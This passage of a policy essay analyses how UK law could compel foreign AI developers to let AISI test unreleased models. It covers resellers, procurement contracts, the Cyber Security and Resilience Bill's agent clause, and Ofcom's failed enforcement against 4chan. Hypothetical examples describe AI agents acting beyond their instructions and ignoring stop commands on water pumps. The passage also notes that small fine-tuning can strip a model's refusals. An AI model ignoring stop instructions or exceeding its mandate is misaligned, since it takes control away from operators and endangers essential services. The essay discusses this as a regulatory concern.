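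An AI statute could copy this system. Suppose an American developer appoints a London reseller, which holds the safety test results and applies to register the new model. AISI asks to test the model a month before launch, and the developer refuses. The reseller reports the refusal, the regulator withholds registration, and no British marketplace may sell the model. The reseller has met its legal duties, so there is no need to punish it for the developer's refusal.

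The comparison with devices is weaker when the developer sells directly. A hospital scanner usually comes into the country through an importer, but a customer in Leeds can open an account with a developer in San Francisco without involving anyone else in Britain. General product safety law doesn't cover these sales, because the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 defines a product as a tangible item. An AI statute would have to bind customers as well as distributors, which is realistic for banks and hospitals but hardly for millions of people with personal subscriptions.

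Developers also change their models more often than manufacturers change scanners, sometimes without changing the name. The statute would have to specify which updates needed a new registration. British customers would always be using an old version if every small update needed one, but if no updates did, a developer could register a weak model and later replace it with a much stronger one.

Existing device law gives the MHRA only limited information about frontier models. If a company builds a triage tool on a rented American model and intends it for medical use, the tool may be a medical device, and a foreign maker would need a Responsible Person. But the documents would describe the tool, and its maker may know little more about the underlying model than any other customer does.

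### Contracts that let regulators in

Financial rules achieve something similar through contracts. When a bank outsources an important function, FCA rules generally require it to ensure that the regulator has effective access to the supplier's premises and to data about the outsourced work. Suppliers accept these terms because they would otherwise lose the business.

Such a contract also affects which documents the bank controls. Under *Lonrho*, a litigant controls a document if it has an enforceable legal right to see it. A bank with a contractual right to see a developer's security tests would therefore find it hard to tell a regulator that it didn't control them, even if the only copies were in California. An ordinary customer has no such right. But the bank's right would normally cover only the service it bought, not a model the developer was still training.

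Parliament could require large British customers to buy frontier models only under contracts that promised AISI access to the next model too. If English law governed the contract, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 would allow AISI to enforce that promise itself, provided the contract gave it that right. But a single British customer would have little bargaining power over a developer that sells the same service worldwide, so the requirement would have to apply to enough customers that the developer would lose substantial revenue by refusing them all.

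Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, gave Britain deep access to its products without being compelled by an access notice, because it wanted to keep selling equipment for British phone networks. In 2010 it opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examined its products and source code for flaws. Huawei paid for the centre under an arrangement with the government, and from 2014 a board that included senior intelligence officials oversaw it.

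In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment could be managed in the long term. One difficulty was confirming that the source code the centre's staff had examined matched the software running in British networks. AISI would have a similar problem if a developer gave it one version of a model and sold another.

### How AI agents came into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

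The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would impose security duties on data centres and let regulators reach suppliers to essential services such as power, water and health care. The Commons passed it in June 2026 without general duties for AI developers.

UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a proposal by Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones to add "an AI product or service" to the definition of a regulated digital service. It was a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain the government's position. The two peers wanted to know whether the definition already covered large language models and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little or no human direction).

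Lord Birt and Lord Londesborough proposed covering software and digital platforms, including anyone who distributes software for other businesses. That wording would have been the most useful for reaching distributors because it could have covered a marketplace that sells a foreign developer's model. Another of Kidron's amendments would have allowed AISI to bring into scope a small digital provider whose service posed a risk disproportionate to its size.

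In September ministers resisted bringing AI vendors into the Bill. However, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs*, reported on 4 September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

The government's position on the Bill then changed quickly. On 12 October, the minister, Narayan, told MPs that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Narayan promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents and said the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services. A week later the government tabled a clause on the loss of oversight or control of AI agents, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October.

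The Bill was still before Parliament in early December. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the Bill can become law. The agent clause is unlikely to delay it, since the government proposed the clause and has a majority in the Commons.

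Pressure to widen the Bill has continued. *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Lords' National Resilience Committee urged ministers to "widen the scope of cyber security regulation". The committee was worried mainly about attacks from Russia, China and Iran, so its criticism is not an argument for testing frontier models before release.

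### What the agent clause could require

The clause lets ministers make detailed rules later through regulations. According to Telecompaper, it is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and ministers will consult industry on the regulations. Until those regulations are in force, the clause requires nobody to open a model to testers.

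The regulations could provide for inspections, tests and penalties. Suppose a water company lets an AI agent adjust its pumps, and the agent starts ignoring instructions to stop. The regulations might require the company to report the incident, keep the agent's logs and let an inspector examine the system. They might also require the company to test an agent before letting it adjust any pumps.

How far this goes depends on who counts as a "regulated person". The Bill's regime covers operators of essential services, certain digital and managed service providers, and suppliers that a regulator has designated as critical. A developer doesn't become a regulated person merely by making an agent that a water company uses. It would have to belong to one of these groups or be covered by new regulations.

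Smith thinks the clause would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". Smith says it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect them, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith also argues that if an energy company or data centre used a model, including an open-weight one, the Bill could cover both the model and its developer as a critical supplier.

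The government's factsheet describes a narrower scope, with duties falling on the operators of essential services. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the factsheet covers the companies that ministers mean to regulate, while Smith covers those they might be able to regulate. An operator's duties can also affect a developer abroad without binding it, because an operator that must test an agent before using it will ask the developer for help.

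But Smith's reading is too broad. A critical supplier has to be a person, such as a company, so a regulator cannot designate a model. Designation also depends on the supplier's role in a British service, so a regulator could not designate a developer with no connection to such a service, wherever the developer was located.

If ministers wrote regulations for foreign developers that reached further abroad than the Act allowed, a developer could ask a court to strike the regulations down. The developer would probably rely on *KBR* to argue that the Act should have been explicit about its reach abroad. The government could reply that the Bill already lets regulators send information notices to recipients outside the UK. That reply is stronger for documents than for inspections in California.

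### When a developer could be a critical supplier

Ministers have planned the designation power for some time. The UK Government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* already proposed enabling regulators to designate "critical suppliers" in 2025. The Bill, as the government introduced it, set four main conditions:

- The supplier provides goods or services directly to an operator of an essential service or to a regulated digital or managed service provider.
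- It relies on network and information systems to do so.
- An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential, digital or managed service.
- That disruption would probably have serious effects on the UK's economy or on daily life there.

The conditions are about what the supplier does for a British service, so a foreign headquarters is no obstacle in itself. The word "directly" is more important for AI, because many businesses buy models through someone else. The results would probably be as follows for a power company that relied heavily on a model:

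| How the power company gets the model | Could a regulator designate the developer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it from the developer, which runs it on its own systems | Yes, if a failure would be serious enough | The power company depends directly on the developer's systems |
| Buys it from a cloud marketplace that runs it | Probably not | The marketplace is the direct supplier, and may already be a regulated cloud provider |
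| Uses a British firm's software, which sends queries to the developer | Probably not | The British firm is the direct supplier |
| Downloads the weights and runs them itself | Very doubtful | A failure of the developer's systems would not stop the model working |

A developer could therefore reduce its chance of designation by selling through intermediaries. It would have to give up some direct customers, but large developers already sell much of their output through cloud providers. Parliament could close this gap by covering indirect suppliers too, but that would make the list of possible critical suppliers enormous.

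Lord Ravensdale wanted to limit the power further. Under an amendment in the August list, a regulator could not designate a supplier "solely on the basis" that it served one operator or public authority. The regulator would have to consider how many services depended on the supplier and whether they could replace it. OpenAI might still meet that test if dozens of utilities used its agents. But the regulator could not designate a new laboratory just because it served one important British customer, even if that customer ran a large part of the power grid.

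Even after designation, the Bill would still cover only the security of computer systems. A regulator could ask how the developer secures the agent that the power company uses, and perhaps about a new model due to replace it, but would struggle to justify testing a separate research model.

### Ordering customers to stop using a supplier

The Bill would also give ministers a power over customers that needs no help from the vendor at all. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, describes amendments that the government published in August to create "vendor-related directions". On national security grounds, a senior minister could order a company in a critical sector to:

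- stop buying from a particular supplier
- restrict its use of that supplier's products or services
- modify, disable or remove equipment that it has already installed

The sectors include energy, water, transport, health and data centres. Ministers could also make regulations specifying other people who, in their view, carry on an essential activity in the UK or provide essential goods or services. A minister could use such regulations to extend the power to a British company that the rest of the Bill does not cover.

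The power is based on the one the government used against Huawei. In 2022 ministers ordered 35 telecoms operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The orders bound the British operators, so compliance did not require Huawei's cooperation or enforcement by a Chinese court.

The new version allows more secrecy. As Martin explains, ministers would not have to designate the vendor publicly or send it a copy of the order. They would normally have to give the vendor a chance to respond, but could skip this on national security grounds. They would have to announce each order and name the company that received it, though they could withhold details and forbid that company to discuss the order. Parliament would get an annual report on the number of orders and the sectors they affected.

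Secrecy may be useful against a hostile supplier, but it makes the power a poor way to obtain access to a model, because a developer cannot respond to pressure it doesn't know about. To bargain with a direction, the government would have to tell the developer that customers would lose the product unless testing went ahead.

The minister would also need a national security reason. A developer's refusal to let AISI test a model might not be enough by itself, particularly if a water company used the model only to draft letters. The case would be stronger if the company planned to let the untested model control treatment works. Even then, the order would keep the model out of the treatment works but would not enable anyone to examine it.

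British customers would bear much of the burden of such an order. A hospital might have to replace software it had spent two years installing, while the American developer lost a fraction of its revenue. Smith similarly complains that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and that regulation already delays them. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which used the US as its baseline and found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

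Those figures show that developers sometimes exclude Britain or launch there later, but not how much an access rule would add to these exclusions and delays, because Britain had no such rule when developers made those decisions. The difference between the UK and the EU fits Smith's explanation, but developers could have had other reasons, such as a lack of computing power or the cost of a wider launch.

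### What distributors and customers could produce

A simpler problem with a notice demanding information is that distributors and customers usually have nothing to test before a model's release. A marketplace might know the launch date, the price and the technical requirements. An app store might have the new version of an app, but the model would be on the developer's servers. Most business customers learn about a new model at the same time as the public.

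A few businesses get early access to a model through programmes that let them try it and prepare their own products. A British bank in such a programme could give the regulator its test results and correspondence with the developer. If the statute allowed it, the regulator could also tell the bank to put questions to the model. But the bank's version would probably have the normal safeguards, and the developer could close the bank's account. Developers might also stop inviting British companies into these programmes, which would hurt the companies more than the developers.

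| Recipient | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace or reseller | Launch plans and contracts; occasionally a finished model | Sales figures, customer complaints and the public version |
| App store | The app, which usually does not contain the model | Download figures, reviews and later versions of the app |
| Business with early access | Its own test results and perhaps a temporary login | Records of how the model performed in its work |
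| Ordinary business customer | Usually nothing | Its settings, logs and incident reports, and the public version |

AISI can buy the public version after release, so it doesn't need a notice to query the model. A notice would be more useful for finding out what happened when people used it. The water company would know what instructions it gave the agent, which controls the agent could operate and what the agent did before the pumps failed. The developer might have only part of that record, especially if the company had connected the agent to its own software.

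Records from several customers could also show a pattern that no single customer would notice. If agents built on one model ignored stop instructions at a water company, a port and a hospital, the regulator would have a strong reason to question the developer. This evidence would come too late to affect the model's release, but it could help testers decide what to look for in the next model.

Customers may not know which model they are using. A hospital might buy scheduling software from a firm in Manchester that rents a model through a cloud company and changes models whenever another becomes cheaper. A notice to the hospital would reveal little more than the software firm's name. A rule that allowed only tested models would have to require each supplier in the chain to tell its customer which model it was providing.

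### Open weights with no British distributor

Open weights can reach British users without a British distributor. For example, a developer in Hangzhou could upload a model's weights to Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and an engineer in Bristol could download them.

Before publication, the regulator would have almost nobody to address. The site may receive the files only minutes before the public does, though it could have them earlier if the developer first uploads them privately. A statute could cover foreign sites with many British users and require them to report private uploads. But a developer that disliked the rule could use another site or publish the files itself.

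Product law has a similar weakness when someone orders a cheap gadget directly from a foreign maker. The buyer is in practice the importer, and regulators cannot inspect every household. Customs officers can at least stop a parcel, but they have no similar chance to intercept a file, and anyone who downloads it can make perfect copies for others.

British businesses sometimes start distributing a model after its developer has published it. A cloud marketplace may offer the model as a service to companies that don't want to run it themselves, or a start-up in Cambridge may adapt the weights and sell the result. A regulator could require either business to register and report incidents. The start-up could also provide full access to its adapted version, because it holds the weights. But neither business could tell the regulator how the Hangzhou developer had trained the original, or give testers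 access to the developer's next model.

A rule for customers can work better for open weights than for closed models in one respect, because AISI can test public weights without the developer's help. Parliament could then allow essential services to run only the versions that AISI had tested. Operators could confirm that they had the right version by computing its hash, a short string of characters that is derived from a file and changes if the file is altered.

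A hash would also change after a harmless adjustment, and companies often adapt open models. AISI could not test thousands of variants, so it would have to exempt small changes or let operators do some of the testing. But small changes are not always safe, because a modest amount of extra training can remove a model's refusals. An operator might sensibly choose a closed model that someone else had already tested, even if it cost more.

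The rule would also not stop people who ignore it. In September, the government rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. That objection is strongest for open weights. A water company that obeyed the rule would not let an untested model control its pumps, but a criminal abroad could still use the same weights to attack them.

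## Enforcement when a foreign developer refuses

Ministers can order British customers to stop using a product, but they cannot make a foreign developer respond to a notice. No UK statute provides for a binding demand for access, so no frontier developer has yet refused one. The best-documented refusal of a similar demand comes from 4chan, the American message board, which has defied Ofcom's information notices since April 2025.

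### Two unanswered requests

4chan's owner is a Delaware company with no UK establishment, according to Burges Salmon. Ofcom found the UK link in the site's own sales material. According to the court opinion quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month and told advertisers that over 7% of its users were British. That is about 1.4 million people, the site's second-largest national audience after the US.

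On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan a notice demanding the company's written assessment of the risk that users would come across illegal content. It got no reply, and opened an investigation on 10 June. In a second notice, Ofcom asked for 4chan's worldwide revenue, which it needs because the maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of that revenue, whichever is greater. 4chan didn't answer that either. When Ofcom warned in August that it planned to fine the company, 4chan objected that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech and that Ofcom had not served its notices properly.

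Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) sets out the penalties that followed:

| Date | Failure | Fixed penalty | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Ignoring the two information notices | £20,000 | £100 |
| March 2026 | No effective age checks to keep children away from pornography | £450,000 | £500 |
| March 2026 | No adequate assessment of the risk from illegal content | £50,000 | £200 |
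| March 2026 | Terms of service that didn't explain how the site protects people from illegal content | £20,000 | £100 |

Ofcom capped the first daily penalty against 4chan at 60 days, and Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms that it reached its £6,000 maximum. 4chan incurred no further penalty under that decision for staying silent after 12 December 2025. The daily penalties in the March decision could run only until 1 June 2026, so they could add at most £48,000 to the £520,000 in fixed penalties.

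Ofcom's fixed penalties for the safety failures were 26 times its penalty for ignoring the notices. In September, Ofcom (2026) similarly fined a pornography provider £700,000 over age checks and £30,000 for not answering an information request. Smaller fines for ignoring notices make sense if a notice is a step towards finding a worse breach. But with an access notice, refusing would be the main breach, and a £20,000 fine would be trivial for a developer. The Online Safety Act allows far larger penalties for ignoring a notice, so Ofcom chose to set these fines low.

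4chan refuses to pay. When Ofcom sent it payment details for the £520,000 in July 2026, its lawyer replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a Lords committee on 6 October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, a combined £135,000 (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*), which is less than 2% of the total.

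A fine can change behaviour even if nobody pays it. The pornography provider brought in age checks. According to an account relayed in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that of the nine providers that had not paid, four had blocked British visitors and three were carrying on as before. Blocking keeps harmful material away from most people in Britain, which is largely what the Online Safety Act is for. But it would be a poor result for an AI regulator, because British users would lose the product and the regulator would still know nothing about the developer's next model.

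### The lawsuit in Washington

4chan and Lolcow LLC, which runs the forum Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on 27 August 2025, before Ofcom had fined 4chan. They asked the court to declare Ofcom's demands unenforceable under American law and to permanently bar Ofcom from enforcing the Act in the United States.

Besides complaining about emailed notices, the two companies claimed, according to Katten, that Ofcom was violating their First Amendment right to freedom of speech, their Fourth Amendment protection from unreasonable searches and their Fifth Amendment right to due process. They also relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally stops American courts treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. They argued that the British Act took away that protection by making websites responsible for users' posts (Taylor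 Wessing, 2025).

In December, Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the case because it was "a foreign state entity" entitled to immunity, as MLex's *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says* (2025) reported. Ofcom did not defend the Online Safety Act on its merits. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments and their agencies from most civil suits in American courts. The forums argued that Ofcom fell under the Act's exception for commercial activity.

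Judge Rudolph Contreras disagreed and dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. According to Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, he reasoned that the exception didn't apply because Ofcom was regulating, which private businesses don't ordinarily do. The forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". Contreras did not decide the constitutional claims, and noted that the companies could challenge Ofcom in Britain or defend themselves if Ofcom went to an American court to collect.

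A British AI regulator would probably enjoy the same immunity, since demanding access to a model under a statute is no more commercial than demanding a risk assessment. American developers could not easily sue it in Washington before it tried to enforce anything there. But the immunity would not help the regulator collect a penalty through an American court.

### Why an American court would not collect the fine

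To take money from a company's bank account in Delaware, Ofcom would first have to turn its penalty into a British court judgment, then persuade an American court to recognise that judgment. Most US states have adopted a uniform statute on foreign money judgments, but it expressly excludes fines and other penalties.

An older common law rule supports the same conclusion. In 1825 Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *The Antelope* that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". In *Huntington v Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court said that a law is penal if it punishes a wrong against the public rather than giving a private person a remedy. Ofcom's penalties punish breaches of a public duty and the money goes to the state, so they are almost certainly penal by this test, even though British law treats them as civil.

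The rule has limits. In 2020 Nevada's supreme court recognised a Canadian securities regulator's order for C$21.7 million, because the order required a man to give up the proceeds of a fraud and could benefit his victims. A regulator could not easily make the same argument for a fine for refusing access, because nobody has yet lost anything that the money could repay.

Britain is in a weak position to object when foreign courts refuse to collect its fines, because English courts also refuse to collect other countries' fines. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments, in force for the UK since July 2025, doesn't help because it covers only civil and commercial matters, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

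American courts can also refuse to enforce a judgment that conflicts with the Constitution. Contreras cited *Matusevitch v Telnikoff* (1995), in which a judge of the same court refused to enforce an English libel award because English law gave the speaker too little protection. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, quotes these passages at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) and takes them as proof that Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America.

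That is probably right about fines, but Contreras's remarks were not part of the ruling and do not bind other judges. Preston Byrne concedes that neither side had briefed the point about penal judgments. Dawes still came close to accepting it, telling the MPs that if foreign courts blocked enforcement, "there will be a point at which we have to accept" that Ofcom won't recover the money.

### Whether model access would meet the same objections

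The rule against penal judgments would apply in full to a fine for refusing an access notice, because the rule doesn't depend on what the regulator wanted. A fine on OpenAI for refusing a test of its model's knowledge of pathogens would be as penal as the fine on 4chan. The regulator also couldn't ask an American court to order the test, because the uniform statute covers only judgments for money and a regulator's demand isn't a judgment.

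The free-speech objection is weaker, because Ofcom wants 4chan to change how it handles its users' posts, while a tester who queries a model in private doesn't tell the developer what the model may say. Courts have also not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?* (Huq, 2026) discusses *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a 2025 Florida case brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming attached to a chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. The judge let it rely on its users' right to receive information, but was "not prepared to hold" at that early stage that the chatbot's words were speech. The company had compared them to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model should qualify.

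A developer would have a better argument against having to write reports. In 2024 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for X in its challenge to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The judges thought the law probably compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects. Chemistry test results are less controversial, but a report on a model's political bias might raise the same problem. A developer told to build a version of its model that doesn't refuse requests could also argue that the government was forcing it to write code. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never ruled on the argument.

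4chan's other claims mostly don't apply to an access notice. Section 230 concerns material from users, whereas an access notice concerns the developer's own model. The Fourth Amendment restrains American officials and generally doesn't apply to a foreign government acting alone, though it could matter if American officials helped with the test. The developer might also argue that having to hand over trade secrets amounts to a taking of its property.

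An American judge who rejected all these constitutional arguments could still refuse to enforce the fine because of the rule on penalties. Making an AI statute more compatible with American free-speech law would therefore do little to help enforce it in the United States, though it might reduce the political reaction.

### Bills to shield American companies

Members of Congress want to make collection impossible by statute. The main proposal is the GRANITE Act (Guaranteeing Rights Against Novel International Tyranny and Extortion). R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) explains that the Act would bar US federal and state courts from recognising or enforcing any judgment, fine, order or demand based on a foreign censorship law. The Act would also remove the immunity that defeated 4chan's lawsuit. An American who received such an order could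 sue the foreign regulator, but could win only a declaration that the order was unenforceable.

Congress did something similar in 2010, when it unanimously passed the SPEECH Act, which stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards.

Whether GRANITE would cover an access notice depends on its definition of a censorship law. The definition includes measures that compel disclosures, if the disclosures would chill expression and an American government's demand for them would conflict with the First Amendment. A demand for the results of a bioweapons test seems to fall well outside that definition. A developer could still sue and argue otherwise, and the British regulator would then have to spend time and money defending a case in Washington that immunity currently lets it avoid.

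The bill was pending in both chambers in the autumn, as H.R. 10174 and S. 5478, and Inserra (2026), in *The GRANITE Act*, was still arguing for it at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, on 18 November. The HOMEFRONT Act (H.R. 10309), which would also remove regulators' immunity, was pending in the House. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Democrats will then control both houses, and many of them have promised to investigate technology companies. A shield for those companies therefore looks less likely, though the 2010 vote shows that the idea can attract both parties.

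Wyoming legislators introduced a harsher version in 2026, with damages of $1 million for each violation or 10% of the defendant's American revenue. R Street, a free-market think tank, liked the aim but thought that a single state could not deter Ofcom and that Congress should handle the matter.

None of these proposals would protect what an American company keeps in Britain, such as a bank account in London. In *GRANITE ACT*, Alexandersson (2026) makes the same point about Europe, where regulators could still act against an American group's local subsidiaries and assets.

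### Seizing assets in Britain

If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the unpaid penalty and send bailiffs to seize those assets, a process Griffiths calls "relatively straightforward". If it has none, Ofcom may need investigators in other countries to find its property and its owners. Some providers have set up in places with secretive company registers to prevent this.

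A foreign AI developer's most valuable assets in the UK are probably the money its customers owe it and its shares in any UK subsidiary. An English court can order someone in England who owes the developer money to pay the regulator instead. If a British bank owed an American developer £5 million for a year's use of its models, the regulator could ask the court for that sum. It could also ask for a charge over the developer's shares in its UK subsidiary, and eventually for their sale. The regulator can pursue the shares because the developer owns them, but it can't take the subsidiary's own money unless the statute makes the subsidiary liable.

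Collecting a fine depends heavily on which company the regulator has fined. If the bank's contract is with a Dublin company in the same group, the bank owes the money to that company and not to the parent. A group that expected a dispute could rewrite its contracts and move its cash out of Britain. The regulator could ask a judge to freeze the assets, but would normally need evidence that the company was likely to put them out of reach.

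### Officers who live in Britain or visit it

A company that ignores an Ofcom notice commits an offence, and so does an officer whose consent, connivance or neglect led to it. But the only punishment for not answering is a fine. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States covers only conduct that both countries can punish with a year or more in prison, so an executive in San Francisco who ignored a notice could not be extradited. Lying to Ofcom can bring two years in prison, so it might qualify for extradition if American law also treated it as a crime.

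Officers are more exposed if they live in Britain or travel there. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, when his plane landed near Paris. The accusations included refusing to give investigators information they had requested. A month later Telegram announced that it would hand over some users' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests. The arrest seems to have influenced that change, but prosecutors also accused Durov of complicity in serious crimes on Telegram, and a developer that declines a safety test has done nothing comparable.

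Ofcom has penalised 4chan but has not announced a prosecution of anyone there. An AI regulator would have more reason to be cautious about prosecuting individuals, because AISI needs developers' staff to keep talking to it. The officers most likely to be within the UK's reach, such as a head of UK sales, also often have no say over access to a model.

### Making other companies withdraw their services

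The Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom act against a service without taking action against its owner. Ofcom can ask a court for two main kinds of order, which it calls business disruption measures. A service restriction order requires payment companies, advertising networks and similar businesses to stop supporting the service in the UK. An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to impede access to it.

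For a full order, the court must be satisfied of several things:

- The provider has broken an enforceable duty under the Act, and is still breaking it.
- There is a further reason to step in. For example, the provider has disobeyed steps that Ofcom ordered, or the risk of harm is too serious to wait for a final decision.
- The order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK, and proportionate to the risk.
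- If Ofcom wants internet providers or app stores to act, restricting payments and advertising would not be enough to prevent significant harm.

A court can make an interim order sooner, but Ofcom must show that the provider is likely to be in breach and that the harm is too serious to wait for the investigation to finish. Griffiths told the Lords that this takes nearly as much evidence as a full order.

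4chan looks like a candidate for a blocking order. Ofcom told it to introduce age checks by 2 April 2026, and the harm to children is easy to explain to a judge, but no court appears to have made an order against it. On 20 October, its lawyer was still describing a block as something Ofcom might seek, and said 4chan had already accepted that consequence. Griffiths's letter to the Lords, written two weeks earlier to suggest ways of strengthening the power, cites no order against any other service.

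The breach must be continuing, so non-payment alone doesn't justify an order if the provider has since obeyed the rules or blocked British visitors. Griffiths asked Parliament to consider changing that. Other suggestions were to allow orders against services that could easily reopen to British users, lower the threshold for interim orders, and let Ofcom impose urgent requirements itself, since going through the courts is slow.

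Answering an information notice is one of the enforceable duties, so a refusal could in theory start the process. But Ofcom would struggle to meet the third condition, because it is hard to show that cutting off an existing chatbot would prevent harm from a model nobody can use yet. An AI statute would need its own version of the process, in which refusing access would be sufficient grounds.

Such an order would hurt a commercial developer far more than it would hurt 4chan. A chatbot company that could not take British card payments or appear in British app stores would lose most of its UK consumer revenue within a month or two. Users could get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country, but few companies would run their customer service that way. The order would also have to name cloud marketplaces, since a bank that reaches a model through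 Amazon doesn't depend on an app store. The developer would know that the disruption to business customers is the main argument against using the order.

### Why 4chan is weak evidence about a large developer

4chan has no British staff or premises and no known British assets. Preston Byrne says American lawyers represented it for free. Its users admire defiance, so refusing Ofcom may even help its business. The case shows little except that a company in that position can ignore any regulator.

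The poor payment rate is also misleading, because Ofcom began with small services that posed particular risks, the vast majority of which are overseas. Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more often, but this is the regulator's forecast and is not backed by any record of fines on large companies. Figures from Preston Byrne give it some support. He counts around 200 American platforms that received what he calls censorship orders from Ofcom, and says that only four refused, all of them his clients. He has no reason to exaggerate how many complied, although many of the 200 may have received only a letter.

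Meta, TikTok and X provide better evidence. In February 2026 Ofcom sent each of them a notice under section 100, the same power behind the notice that 4chan ignored, asking for six kinds of information, including user numbers and details of content moderation. None of the companies disputed that the section covered it. They asked the High Court in London to quash the notices and lost on 30 October, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reported.

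Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) describes two of the companies' five grounds. They said Ofcom was using its general power to get round the limits of a separate scheme for transparency reports, which had not yet started. The judges replied that the transparency scheme was about publishing information, while Ofcom wanted this information for its own work. TikTok also said Ofcom had decided by late 2024 that it wanted an in-house database and found a legal justification afterwards. The judges accepted that Ofcom might have wanted the data for some time, but found that Ofcom had kept an open mind and consulted before sending the notices.

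Meta has a second case against Ofcom, over the use of worldwide revenue to calculate penalties. The High Court's *Meta Platforms Inc -v- Ofcom* (2026) records that in March a judge gave Meta permission to proceed. Meta called the possible penalties "unprecedented" in argument, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. Companies seldom spend this much contesting a fine they think is uncollectable, so Meta probably thinks Ofcom could collect one.

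OpenAI, Google and Anthropic look much more like Meta than 4chan. They have London offices and many British customers, and they want government work. In 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to give 2,500 of its staff ChatGPT, and in early 2026 the government picked Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK. A company that openly defied a statutory notice would find it harder to win the next such contract. It would also have to explain any unpaid penalty to its investors and to large customers whose regulators ask about their suppliers.

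But a large developer has options that 4chan lacks. It can challenge the notice in court. Meta, TikTok and X lost when they did this, but the process took about eight months from the date of the notices. If the notice were suspended in the meantime, the model would be on sale before the judgment. A large developer can also ask the US government for help more easily than 4chan can, and it can threaten to withhold its products from British customers who rely on them.

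That last threat limits how large a fine can usefully be. Suppose a developer earns £10 billion a year worldwide, including £400 million from Britain. A penalty of 10% of worldwide revenue would be £1 billion, or two and a half years of British sales. The developer might do better to leave, abandon whatever assets it had in the country and let the regulator try to collect the fine in Delaware. A penalty of £40 million would be easier to collect and might be more persuasive, because paying it, or letting the testers in, would cost much less than giving up the British market.

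## Five ways to draft the reach, tested on three developers

A penalty matters only if the statute covers the developer. That depends on the link to the UK that the statute requires, which Parliament could draft in at least five ways. In each version below, the Act lets a regulator give an access notice to a developer to which "this Part" applies, about any frontier model, whether or not it has been released.

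- Presence formula: "This Part applies to a developer if the developer, or another company in its group, has an office, laboratory or branch in the United Kingdom."
- User formula: "This Part applies to a developer if a significant number of people in the United Kingdom use an AI product that the developer provides, directly or through another person."
- Supply formula: "This Part applies to the developer of a model if the developer intends to supply that model in the United Kingdom, directly or through another person."
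- Harm formula: "This Part applies to the developer of a model if the regulator has reasonable grounds to believe that the model could cause serious harm in the United Kingdom, wherever anyone holds it."
- Operator formula: "This Part applies to a developer if the developer supplies an AI model or service directly to an operator of an essential service in the United Kingdom."

The word "directly" in the operator formula comes from the conditions for critical suppliers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

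### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies each finish training a frontier model in March and plan to release it in June. The regulator wants its testers to start in April.

LabCo is a Californian company with a research subsidiary in London, where eight people test its unreleased models on computers in Virginia. The parent sells a chatbot to British users and has a contract with a British power company.

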